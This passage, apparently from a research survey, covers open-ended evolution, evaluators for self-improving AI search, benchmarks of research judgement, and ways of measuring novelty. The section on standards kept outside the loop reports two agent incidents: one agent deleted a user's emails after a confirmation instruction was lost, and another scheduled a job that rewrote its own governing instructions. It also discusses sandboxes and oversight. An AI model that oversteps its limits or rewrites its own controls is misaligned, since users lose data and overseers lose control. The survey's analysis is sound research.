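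Zong and colleagues recommend similar tests, including evaluators kept out of the search, matches against earlier versions and experiments that remove one component at a time. Such tests do not end the regress, because the experts and the repair records are further standards that could be wrong. However, a mistake would go unnoticed only if it affected several independent sources in the same way. Confidence in an evaluator can therefore grow without a final judge, as long as the sources are independent.

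### How well experts and models judge research

Tests like these assume that experts can tell good work from bad where no measurement exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined that assumption for AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals for each research question. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

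The researchers' estimated agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% for revised preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. Even here, they had to decide which human judgements to count, and they chose the clearest cases. A judge that does well on these pairs may do worse on the close decisions that research groups often face.

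The 77% estimate is also unusual because the two scores being compared could come from different people. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from the researchers in the opposite discussion pair. When they used only pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualified.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs, or about 55, where 77% would be about 71. Guessing would score between roughly 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts, and nearly all the models fell in that range. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark is too small to rank models, but it gives no sign that their rapid gains elsewhere have carried over to this kind of judgement.

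Fable 5 agreed with the researchers more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 belong to the full set of 92, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18, which is well below chance and unlikely to be random error. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happens because models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how closely each proposal addresses it.

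In a discussion of *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that neither the researchers nor the model, Fable 5, had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might raise the model's score, but it might also change the labels.

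A more serious problem is that the labels record which projects researchers preferred, not which ones succeeded. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them, and would score lower as a result. *TASTE* can show that an evaluator has come close to expert opinion, but it could not identify an evaluator that had become better than the experts.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a standard that needs no panel. They gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals and compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities in the ideas proposed and the work cited. This standard also favours conformity, since an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count against the model that proposed it.

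In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention claims from broader analyses that AI's taste in experiments has already passed a human expert baseline. It may be easier to judge how well an experiment is designed for a given question than whether the question is worth asking.

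Models do very well once people have settled what to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy, and judged the methods on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that people still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising and why. In the terms used above, these agents improve S under a given Ω, whereas *TASTE* tests part of what a good Γ would need.

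### Standards kept outside the loop

The safety case for fixed standards starts from the fact that a judgement about a changing system goes out of date. Sheth and colleagues define the estimated risk of a future output A as

Rₜ(A) = expected harm from A, given what an observer knows at time t

An output is acceptable if this risk is no higher than a threshold ε. A system may produce an acceptable output and later produce one whose risk is far above ε, so a single inspection cannot certify the whole process. For example, a safety test of an agent that can only edit files is weak evidence about the same agent after it has written itself a tool for sending email.

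Sheth and colleagues describe two reported incidents with OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent act on a user's behalf. In one, the user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent's working memory filled up, the program compressed it, and the instruction was lost. The agent then began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour. People noticed only two weeks later. In both cases, the standard for the agent's behaviour was stored where the agent's own operation could erase or rewrite it. A confirmation step enforced by the email service would have stayed in place after the compression, and a read-only file would have prevented the second incident.

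For these reasons, Sheth and colleagues want some rules that a system may never break. Zong and colleagues likewise call for sandboxes, continuous monitoring, points where people can intervene and the ability to return to a verified earlier state. Sheth and colleagues also suggest oversight that evolves alongside the system, so that it can recognise new hazards that no fixed list anticipated. But an overseer that evolves can also drift, so it needs evaluating too. One compromise is to let the overseer add restrictions but allow only people to remove them. The overseer's mistakes would then tend to make the system too cautious, at least until someone reviewed them.

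Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way conflict between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. As evidence, they cite OpenClaw, which grew to more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its public collection of skills. This example shows that safety work fell behind, but it doesn't show that this was unavoidable. An automatic check that takes little compute could make the same system safer without slowing it noticeably. The conflict is real only for the few systems that already use the best available checks.

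Ecoffet and colleagues give a stronger argument for the value of loose control. Biological evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. People then used reason to question their inherited desires, and much of what they value, including art, justice and deliberate limits on family size, does nothing to maximise reproduction. If evolution had held people strictly to that criterion, most of this would not exist. By analogy, a search whose products can never depart from its original standard may exclude its best results.

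The analogy is weaker as advice, because people judge the outcome by their own values. Birth control is a failure by the standard of natural selection, which is reproduction. Designers of an AI system would be in the position of natural selection, and they might not welcome a departure from their standards. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a capable system might pursue a trivial goal without questioning it. The historical evidence on control is also mixed. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected.

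How much a fixed standard limits creativity depends on what it fixes. A ban on editing the scoring harness or sending email without permission rules out very few ideas about mathematics or robot gaits, while a permanent definition of a good proof or paper constrains every result. The case for keeping standards outside the loop is stronger for limits on what a system may do than for criteria of quality, where a mistaken verdict usually wastes effort and people can correct it later.

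Some limits have to apply before evaluation, because testing a dangerous candidate may itself cause harm. Ecoffet and colleagues propose benchmarks for this problem. In one, a novelty search must find as many different robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. In another, a MAP-Elites search must fill a list of desirable cells with good solutions and never discover a high-scoring solution for any cell on a forbidden list. These benchmarks would measure how much novelty a search loses when part of its space is off limits.

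## Whether a changing evaluator can enlarge the search space

Excluding part of a search space makes it smaller, but it is less obvious whether a new evaluator can make the space larger. Taylor argues that it cannot. On this view, a system that changes only how it judges candidates will keep exploring kinds of behaviour it could already produce.

### Generation, evaluation and reproduction

Taylor describes every evolving system, natural or artificial, with three equations. The first covers generation, which turns a stored description into a working individual. In slightly simplified notation, it is

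p = M(g, a, b; L)

Here g is the genotype, such as an animal's DNA or a controller's list of weights, and p is the phenotype, the resulting body and behaviour. M maps g to p. The outcome can also depend on the non-living surroundings (a), other organisms (b) and fixed laws (L). In nature, L is physics and chemistry, and in a simulation it is the simulator's rules.

The second equation covers evaluation:

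(l, s, m) = E(p, a, b; L)

E determines how long the individual lives (l), when and how often it reproduces (s), and with which mates, if any (m). Nothing has to act as a judge; a bird's survival, for example, depends partly on whether its wings work under the laws of aerodynamics.

The third equation covers reproduction:

g′ = R(p, m; L)

R produces a new genotype, g′, by copying, mutating and mixing parents' genes, and the schedule s determines when this happens. R takes the phenotype as input so that the equation can also describe the inheritance of traits acquired during life.

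If evaluation and reproduction never changed and individuals did not affect one another, a population would improve only until no available mutation helped. Taylor lists 13 ways organisms could prevent this. In each, an organism alters one of the three functions or its inputs, either for its own lineage or for others. The table gives examples for each function. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) describes Physis and EvoMachina, the two systems in the table not mentioned earlier.

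| Process altered | Biological example | Computational example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Changes in how an embryo develops from its genes | Physis, where programs can modify the mapping from code to behaviour |
| Evaluation | Faster predators, which make slow prey die sooner | Hillis's parasites, which change the lists that networks must sort |
| Reproduction | Changes in how accurately cells copy DNA | EvoMachina, where the programs that cause mutations can themselves mutate |

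Organisms mostly influence evaluation by changing its inputs. For example, a beaver that builds a dam changes the surroundings in which it and its neighbours live. It is rarer for organisms to change the evaluation function itself. Taylor's example is a species intelligent enough to farm, which decides which plants and animals breed.

Better mutations or a better mapping can free a population that is stuck, but it will still stop once it reaches the best result under a fixed evaluation standard. It can keep moving indefinitely only if the standard or the conditions it depends on keep changing.

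### The argument applied to the walker

Taylor's conclusion is that all 13 routes keep a population moving within a given space of behaviours and that none of them expands the space. They therefore lead only to exploratory open-endedness. One way to see this is to write out the space:

P = every M(g, a, b; L) for the genotypes and surroundings that the system can produce

E does not appear in this definition, so changing E cannot add anything to P.

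For POET's two-legged walker, g is the list of about 2,800 weights, and M runs the resulting network in the fixed body. L is the simulator's physics, a is the obstacle course, E is the scoring formula with its pass marks, and R makes small random changes to the weights. If we replaced the distance score with a score for height off the ground, the system would keep controllers it used to discard, and it might soon find an impressive jump. But the weights that produce the jump were already in the search space. If the simulator has no air, rewarding time off the ground can produce longer jumps but not gliding.

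New courses complicate this because the definition of P includes the surroundings. A walker on flat ground has no stump to jump over. But POET's course generator could make stumps from the start, so P already included jumping over them. Enhanced POET enlarged P by using a generator that could describe many more landscapes, but its designers, not the search, made that change.

The argument is strong for the walker but weaker as a general claim about new kinds of things. Taylor points out that biological evolution did not expand its space either, because physics always allowed flight. Flight was a transformational novelty only relative to a reference model that lacked the concept. A search can therefore produce a transformational novelty without changing P, provided P contains things that the reference model cannot describe. Changing the evaluator might lead the search to them. The argument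 shows that this change is not enough by itself, and that it cannot produce such a novelty if P contains no such things.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic evaluation

Evaluation is extrinsic when a special-purpose rule acts on the evolving system from outside, and intrinsic when it arises from the system's own components and dynamics. POET's scoring formula is extrinsic. Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, has intrinsic evaluation because programs persist by copying themselves, but its generation process is extrinsic because a simulated processor always interprets the code in the same way. Taylor classifies novelty search as extrinsic because people write the novelty calculation.

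Designers can also write a program that changes an extrinsic evaluator, but Taylor argues that the program can only make the kinds of changes they built into it. For example, it might adjust the three constants in the walker's score every thousand rounds. It could make posture matter more or effort matter less, but it could never reward height, because height isn't in the formula. An intrinsic process can change in ways nobody planned, and how easily it changes can also evolve.

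This limit is much looser when the evaluator is a program that a language model can rewrite. The meta-agent in the Red Queen Gödel Machine could write a reviewer that measures a quality the system's designers never considered. But the rule for replacing reviewers is still hard-coded, so measuring that quality won't help a new reviewer replace the current one unless it also raises the new reviewer's score on the anchor. The system is therefore restricted mainly in which evaluators it selects, and much less in which ones it can write.

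Making evaluation fully intrinsic might not help. Taylor warned in *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems*, an earlier version of the argument, that it could remove any objective notion of fitness and leave a system that does little more than produce random individuals. An organism that fully controlled its own evaluation could give itself offspring regardless of what it did. Taylor thought it might be more productive to let organisms control one part of the process, such as mate choice.

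Selection pressure can also change under a hard-coded score. Banzhaf and colleagues call such a score a "shortcut", because it replaces reproductive success that would otherwise emerge from interactions. They argue that open-endedness is still possible if the same behaviour can earn different scores depending on the other individuals present. Suppose the score is the amount of food eaten, and 100 units are shared equally among the animals that can eat it. Each animal gets 25 units when there are four animals but only 5 when there are 20. As the group grows, a mutant that can eat something else gains an advantage, even though the scoring formula stays the same.

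### Laws, components and combinations

Taylor thinks new kinds of behaviour depend on the laws of the world and on what its organisms are made of. A designer can provide more possibilities by building a simulation with richer laws, or by letting the system use outside resources, as when trading programs find new sources of data on the internet.

Adding memory can enlarge what a system can do. Banzhaf and colleagues describe a hierarchy of machines that differ in their access to memory. A machine with only a fixed number of internal states cannot check whether brackets match when they can be nested to any depth, because it eventually runs out of states to track the depth. A machine that can also store a growing stack of symbols, and read the top one, can do it. Even after a million generations of selection for bracket-matching, each of the simpler machines would still fail at some depth.

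The system also has to reach the new possibilities, and components with properties in several domains make this easier. Physical objects have mechanical, electrical and chemical properties at once. A structure that evolved for one property may be useful for another, which biologists call exaptation. Taylor calls a component that opens a new domain in this way a "transdomain bridge". In one of Taylor's examples, a machine made of turning cogwheels gains a rod that strikes a metal sheet on each turn. If the reference model covers only movement, the regular sound is a transformational novelty.

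Simulated components usually lack such spare properties. A simulated rod makes no sound unless a programmer has included sound. Taylor's most impressive artificial examples come from experiments with physical equipment. *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building* (Taylor, 2021) suggests how a world like Tierra could approximate these properties. Its designers could include an instruction that the first program does not use, such as one that reads the computer's clock. A mutation might then give a descendant access to the time.

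New functions can also come from combining parts. Taylor calls a combination additive when it gives more of what the parts already provided, as when batteries connected in series give a higher voltage. Arranging simple instructions into an algorithm is non-additive, because the algorithm can do something that none of the instructions does alone. Additive changes can still make new functions possible later. A higher voltage may drive a chemical reaction that was impossible before. Similarly, the first animal with a segmented body may have been unremarkable, even though segmentation later allowed new ways of moving.

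In Taylor's equations, all of these factors belong to the laws, the surroundings or the mapping M. None of them requires a new evaluator.

### Endless in theory and endless in practice

Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish theoretically open-ended systems, which could produce novelty forever, from effectively open-ended ones, which can still produce novelty from their present state even if they must eventually run out.

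They conjecture that no finite system made of discrete parts can be theoretically open-ended. One reason is that the number of parts a unit needs grows exponentially with its level of organisation. If every unit contains m units from the level below, a unit at level k contains mᵏ basic parts. When m is 100, a single unit at level 6 needs a trillion parts, which might fill the whole simulation. Selection also becomes less effective as the number of competing units at the top falls.

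The walker's search space is finite too. If the computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the number of possible controllers has about 27,000 digits. No search could try them all, but this does not make the walker effectively open-ended. Most of those controllers may fall over or move almost exactly like another one, so a search could run out of useful new gaits long before it runs out of controllers.

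*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) discusses a mathematical model by Gregory Chaitin that is open-ended in theory. In one version, each new program has to produce a larger number than the last. There is no largest number, so the challenge never ends. But no real computer could run the model exactly, because that would require determining whether any given program will ever finish, which no algorithm can do in general.

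Chaitin's model also shows that a search can be endless without changing its standard or producing new kinds of things. Its rule is always "produce a larger number". If the reference model already covers programs and the numbers they produce, every success is only an exploratory novelty.

### When the candidates are programs

With enough time and memory, a general-purpose programming language such as Python can express any computation. This suggests that a system that writes Python has a complete search space from the start, which no new evaluator, law or component could enlarge. *AI-GAs* (2019) proposes a similar ideal for environments and calls a way of describing them "Darwin Complete" if it can produce every possible learning environment.

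If this is right, a changing evaluator can only change which parts of the space a search reaches. *A Computable Piece of Uncomputable Art whose Expansion May Explain the Universe* (2021) makes this point about the space of all programs. Every general-purpose way of generating programs covers the same ones, but the order of the search strongly affects what it finds.

The claim of completeness holds for the space of programs (genotypes, in Taylor's terms) but not for the space of things they can produce (phenotypes). *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to edit Python programs that design two-dimensional walking robots. The programs could contain loops, functions and any calculation, but the simulator accepted only a list of point masses and the springs between them.

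Continuing progress may not require rules that support universal computation. In *Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution in Immigration Games*, Turney (2020) evolved starting patterns for two-player versions of the Game of Life under 39 sets of rules. Turney called a run open-ended if its patterns kept getting better at beating random opponents. All 13 sets of rules known to support universal computation met this standard, but so did others. The successful rules all allowed patterns to grow.

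The runs lasted only 50 generations, and Turney counted three sets of rules as open-ended even though their patterns won only 50% to 52% of games against random opponents. The standard also measured improvement at only one game, so it cannot show whether new kinds of patterns appeared. Still, the results suggest that a world's ability to support any computation is a poor predictor of how far evolution in it will go.

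Web access enlarges what a program can do in ways that a general-purpose language alone cannot. The program can obtain new data such as each day's news, use other people's software, and produce results that people respond to. The web itself also keeps changing. But this enlargement comes from the connection, which someone has to allow, and a new evaluator can only encourage the system to use it.

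Lehman and colleagues propose that agents could also enrich their world by leaving inventions in it. The invention of doors created a use for keys, which created a use for lock picks. They argue that this process might never end if the inventions were programs. In Taylor's scheme, inventions count only as exploration because they are changes to the surroundings. The two views are compatible if the inventions can combine into new functions, because Taylor accepts non-additive combination as a source of new kinds. The experiment with walking robots did not test the proposal, since the robots left nothing for others to use.

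### What a new evaluator can bring within reach

A defender of changing evaluators can accept that they add nothing to P but argue that the practical question is which behaviours a search will find. Suppose a new behaviour requires ten particular changes, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a new candidate. If the evaluator gives no credit until all ten are present, the search needs about 10³⁰ candidates on average. At a billion candidates per second, that would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. If a series of evaluators rewards each change in turn, the search needs about 10,000 candidates.

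Real searches show the same effect on a smaller scale. Novelty search solved Lehman and Stanley's harder maze far more often than search guided by the distance score, although both methods searched the same space of possible robot networks. Taylor says he is interested in effective open-endedness, so this difference should count.

Taylor's 2021 paper comes close to accepting this for generation. It borrows game researcher Michael Cook's distinction between possibility space, which is everything we can imagine or describe, and generative space, which is everything a particular system can produce. Taylor writes that more complex ways of interpreting genes create new generative spaces, which make complex organisms more likely. But if making something more likely is an important contribution when M changes, it should also be one when E changes.

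Better generators can have a similar effect. Lehman and colleagues introduced up to five bugs into a short program that checks whether four bits contain an odd number of 1s. With all five bugs present, ordinary random mutation failed to repair the program in a single step in 100,000 attempts, while a language model trained on programmers' edits sometimes succeeded. In both cases, the search space contained the repaired program and the evaluator was the same set of tests.

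In recent systems, evaluators can also affect the generator directly. Taylor's E determines only lifespan, reproduction and mates, but DUET's grader writes critiques that help an update agent revise the solver. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the coder and the reviewer share code, so work on one can change the other. A new evaluator may therefore change what the system proposes as well as what it keeps. The space of possible programs stays the same, but evaluators have more influence over which programs the search can reach than they do in Taylor's equations.

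To build on a new kind of thing, a system has to be able to use it as a component as well as reward it. *Open-Endedness: Definitions and Shortcuts* (Stepney and Beslon, 2016) gives the example of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. An observer sees a glider as a single moving object, but the program still updates individual cells and has no way to use gliders as building blocks. Programmers who expect gliders can write code that detects them and adds them to the simulation as components. Making a system that does this for something nobody expected is much harder. An evaluator might detect the new pattern, but the generator would then have to turn it into a component.

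Stepney and Beslon considered this an open research problem. Nine years later, Abramsky and colleagues wrote that there was still no practical way to model changes to the rules that govern how a system's structure evolves. They doubted, for example, that a system like EvoMachina would ever invent a way to combine two parents' genes if it began with only mutation.

Coding agents that edit themselves can already do part of this. When an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine writes itself a useful tool, its descendants inherit it and can build further tools on it. Taylor's argument places few limits on such an agent if it also has access to the web, because its space already contains far more than any reference model is likely to describe. Its progress will depend mainly on what its language model proposes and what its evaluator keeps.

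## How open-endedness is detected and measured

Enhanced POET measures progress by counting solved environments. This works for systems that pair environments with agents, but most evolving systems have no such pairs. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in artificial systems, have looked for measures that apply to any evolving population. Mutation constantly changes every population, so a useful measure has to separate adaptive novelty from chance variation.

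### Counting what persists

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, treat an innovation as important if it persists. Their method, known as evolutionary activity statistics, starts with a choice of components, which can be genes, whole genotypes or families of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by 1 for every time step in which the component exists. Three quantities follow from the counters at any moment:

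diversity = number of components present

mean activity = sum of all counters / diversity

new activity = sum of the counters between a₀ and a₁ / diversity

The limits a₀ and a₁ mark a narrow band just above the age that a component could easily reach by luck. Suppose three genotypes have counters at 10, 4 and 1, and the band runs from 4 to 5. Diversity is 3, mean activity is 15 / 3 = 5, and new activity is 4 / 3, or about 1.3. Only the genotype at 4 counts as a new success, because the youngest may soon vanish and the oldest passed the band some time ago.

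To find a₀, researchers run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system without natural selection. Bedau and colleagues built one for Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. Both systems have the same mutation rate. Whenever an agent in Echo is born or dies, the same event happens to a randomly chosen lineage or individual in the shadow, so a shadow genotype can last a long time only by chance. If hardly any shadow genotypes last more than three steps, a counter of 4 in Echo is evidence that the genotype is useful.

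Bedau and colleagues sort long-term behaviour into three classes. A bounded quantity is one that does not keep growing without limit.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2. Bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3. Unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

In class 3, total activity grows because the number of components grows. Bedau and colleagues found this pattern in the fossil record but not in Echo. The comparison is uneven because they counted genotypes in Echo but families of species in the fossil record. The fossil record also has no neutral shadow, so they assumed that any family that left fossils was reasonably well adapted. They acknowledge that a system's class may depend on which components one counts.

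Persistence is an imperfect sign of innovation. If selection preserves an old genotype unchanged, its counter keeps rising even though nothing new has happened. Alastair Channon therefore proposed using the median counter instead of the mean, to reduce the influence of a few very old components. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that the median still rises if selection preserves more than half of the components. They add that it is fairly easy to build a system that reaches the most open-ended class without doing anything most researchers would call open-ended.

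### The four MODES measures

Dolson and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and use MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) to measure four signs of it separately. They use a persistence filter instead of a neutral shadow, which can be difficult to build. The filter keeps a genome only if it has living descendants t generations later. If t is 50, a genome from generation 100 counts only if its lineage is still alive in generation 150.

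A short filter removes harmful mutations, which tend to die out quickly, but neutral ones take longer to remove. In a well-mixed population of N asexual individuals without selection, the median time until everyone descends from a single earlier individual is 2N generations, or 1,000 generations for a population of 500. Selection shortens this considerably, but some lineages still pass by luck, so the filter removes the effects of chance less thoroughly than a neutral shadow.

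The filter also ignores parts of a genome that do nothing. To find them, researchers replace each instruction with a blank one and check whether fitness changes. The remaining instructions are the genome's informative sites. Dolson and colleagues then calculate:

- **Change:** the number of persistent genomes that were not in the previous persistent set.
- **Novelty:** the number of persistent genomes that have never been in any earlier persistent set.
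- **Complexity:** the largest number of informative sites in any persistent genome.
- **Ecology:** the Shannon entropy of the persistent genomes, which is high when there are many types in similar numbers.

Suppose the filter keeps genomes P and Q at one checkpoint and Q, R and S at the next, and R had also passed at a much earlier checkpoint. Change is 2, because R and S were not in the previous set, but novelty is 1, because only S had never passed before. A population that cycled between old forms would keep scoring on change but not on novelty. If Q, R and S are equally common, the entropy is about 1.58 bits, but if Q makes up 98% of the population and R and S 1% each, it falls to 0.16 bits.

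Dolson and colleagues applied all four measures both in Avida, a world of self-copying programs, and to strings of 0s and 1s evolving under an artificial fitness function. An earlier study adapted them to Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) therefore seem to go too far when they object, in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, that some of these measures make sense only in Avida. But adapting the measures to Chromaria took judgement, because complexity there meant the number of elements in a creature's neural network, which is not directly comparable with a count of useful instructions in Avida.

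### Whether growing complexity and diversity are enough

A simple model by Arend Hintze shows that these quantities may reveal little about the kind of novelty. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) describes the model and disputes the conclusions Hintze draws from it.

In Hintze's model, each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a genome written in three symbols: left, right and forward. It earns points for every square it crosses, but fewer for squares that many other agents cross, so the best route depends on where the others go. Hintze measured complexity as the compressed size of a genome, which grew exponentially. Diversity also grew, measured as the number of single-symbol edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another.

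Hintze claimed that the model met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution but found its behaviour underwhelming. He concluded that researchers needed better definitions of complexity and diversity, and that open-endedness might then follow naturally.

Taylor replies that reaching a certain level of complexity and continuing to innovate are different goals. Tierra produced complex and diverse programs early on but no significant innovations after that. Hintze's model also has no way to produce a new kind of behaviour, because each symbol stands for exactly one move and the world has no physics through which a sequence of moves could acquire another function. The model can only keep finding new routes, which is exploratory open-endedness.

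The MODES measures would probably not reveal this limit. Blanking one move shifts the rest of the route, so nearly every symbol in a long genome could count as informative. New routes would register as novelty, and a population spread over many routes would score well on ecology. Hintze could answer that a proper definition of complexity would exclude routes that merely get longer, but writing that definition would require a reference model to explain why a longer route is not a new kind of thing.

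### Updating the reference model or keeping the first one

Taylor and Banzhaf et al. agree that a transformational novelty is one that requires a new concept, but they compare it with different models. Banzhaf et al. use the current model, which gains a concept each time one is needed, while Taylor uses the model that observers applied at the start. This difference matters for the origins of flight, for example, if the initial model covers animals that move over land or through water but has no concept of flight.

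| Event | Updated model (Banzhaf and colleagues) | Initial model (Taylor) |
|---|---|---|
| Insects evolve flight | Transformational | Transformational |
| Pterosaurs evolve flight | Expansive | Transformational |
| Birds evolve flight | Expansive | Transformational |
| Bats evolve flight | Expansive | Transformational |

The same history contains one transformational novelty by the first method and four by the second. If new groups of flying animals kept appearing forever but no other new concept was ever needed, Taylor would call the system transformationally open-ended. Banzhaf and colleagues would still call it open-ended, because their definition includes expansive novelties, but they would count only one transformational event, which had already happened.

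Taylor counts the later cases because each such transition opens up new possibilities, whether or not it is the first of its kind. Bird flight, for example, made ways of life possible that insect flight had not. This is a good reason to treat the evolution of bats as more than another variation. But the initial model alone does not pick out such cases. That model does not include wings, so it cannot describe a slightly longer wing on an existing bird either. It would be absurd to call that change transformational, and the requirement to open up new possibilities rules it out.

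Updating the model is also difficult because observers must decide how broad each new concept is. If they add "flight" after the insects, pterosaurs are an expansive novelty, but if they add only "flight on insect wings", pterosaurs may require another new concept. The broader the concepts, the fewer novelties count as transformational. A count of transformational novelties therefore means little without the reference model, the breadth of its concepts and the rule for updating it.

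### Novelty as surprise to a learning observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, replace the list of concepts with an observer who makes predictions. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be programs, designs or scientific papers. The observer predicts each artifact from the earlier ones, and a loss function measures the error. Let ℓ(t, T) be the loss on artifact T for an observer who has seen only the first t artifacts, and let E denote the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

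novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The novelty condition requires that, for an observer who has seen the history only up to time t, there is always a more surprising artifact still to come. The learnability condition requires that an observer who has seen more of the history can predict any given artifact better. Together they express Lisa Soros's idea, adopted by Hughes and colleagues, that observers should be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

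The invented losses below are for artifacts 4, 5 and 6, in that order. For novelty, the numbers should rise within a cell. For learnability, each number should be lower than the one in the same position in the cell to its left.

| System | After seeing 1 artifact | After seeing 2 | After seeing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended so far | 6, 8, 10 | 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Television showing static | 7, 7, 7 | 6, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5 |
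| Television switching to unrelated channels | 5, 7, 9 | 5, 7, 9 | 5, 7, 9 |
| The same artifact repeated | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Static fails the novelty condition because no frame is harder to predict on average than any other. The observer can learn how often each shade of grey appears, but its prediction loss then stops falling at a level set by the randomness of the static. Repetition fails for the same reason, though the loss falls to zero. The channel-switching television may keep surprising the observer, but it fails the learnability condition because knowing the earlier channels does not help predict the next one.

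The novelty condition requires surprise to keep growing, but the increases can become arbitrarily small. Losses of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, with each increase half the previous one, would satisfy it without ever exceeding 2. No finite experiment can confirm the condition, since it refers to everything the system will ever produce. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a vast set of simulated tasks, whose novelty starts to level off after about a month of training.

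This definition is stricter about repeats than Taylor's. Bats would surprise an observer whose knowledge stopped before the first insects flew, but perhaps no more than the insects would. In that case, bats would not help meet the novelty condition, which requires surprise to grow.

#### How much depends on the observer

Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues consider the series of Go-playing programs that a system produces as it trains against itself. The series is open-ended for an expert, who keeps seeing surprising moves and can learn from them. It is not open-ended for an average player, who eventually finds the play too strange to learn from. Nor is it open-ended for an imagined oracle that already knows perfect play and predicts only how often each program will beat it, because the oracle is never surprised.

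Learnability also depends on the reader's memory. Someone reading a series of increasingly difficult encyclopedia articles may forget what a derivative is before reaching the chain rule. The earlier article then no longer helps, and the series is not learnable for that reader.

The loss function determines which differences count, much as a behaviour descriptor does in novelty search. Hughes and colleagues require observers to choose the loss without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's output, invent a series of surprising artifacts and credit the system with them.

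They argue that the definition is still objective once someone specifies the observer. For example, an experiment can measure how well human observers predict the next artifact. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if being reasonable means approximating Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computable pattern and favours simple ones. No real observer can carry it out exactly, and eventual agreement would not settle disputes about a month-long run.

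The observer can be part of the system. In *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), one program generates teammates with whom an agent cooperates poorly but could learn to cooperate. The system counts as open-ended under the definition because its teammates are new to the agent and the agent can learn from them. This is a useful test of whether the agent can still learn from training, but it provides little evidence that a person would find the hundredth teammate different in kind from the tenth.

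### Behaviour that escapes the measure

All these methods fix something before the run, such as the components, the loss function or an initial set of concepts. Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that this is a mistake because an open-ended system will eventually behave in ways its current model does not cover, and any measure based on that model will miss the new behavior. They think researchers should focus on the mechanisms that produce open-endedness instead of only trying to quantify it.

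They developed the argument using Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are strings of program code. When two molecules meet, one may copy the other. Copying errors produce new replicators and also parasites, which are copied by other molecules but never copy them. A measure designed for the original replicators might count how many copies each molecule makes. Parasites would score zero even while they were taking over the population.

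*Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2020) identified all three of Banzhaf's types of novelty in Stringmol. Stringmol's molecules can modify their own code, so the system could use some of the novelties itself, but others were visible only to an outside observer.

Their later study examined eight long runs of a version in which molecules occupy positions in space. The runs were originally meant to test whether spatial structure protects replicators from parasites, and it did. But the replicators and parasites also entered an arms race that produced new behaviours. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) explains that the study first used a general measure of non-neutral evolutionary activity, then added measures designed for particular innovations. Stepney and Hickinbotham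 argue that any study of open-endedness will need both steps.

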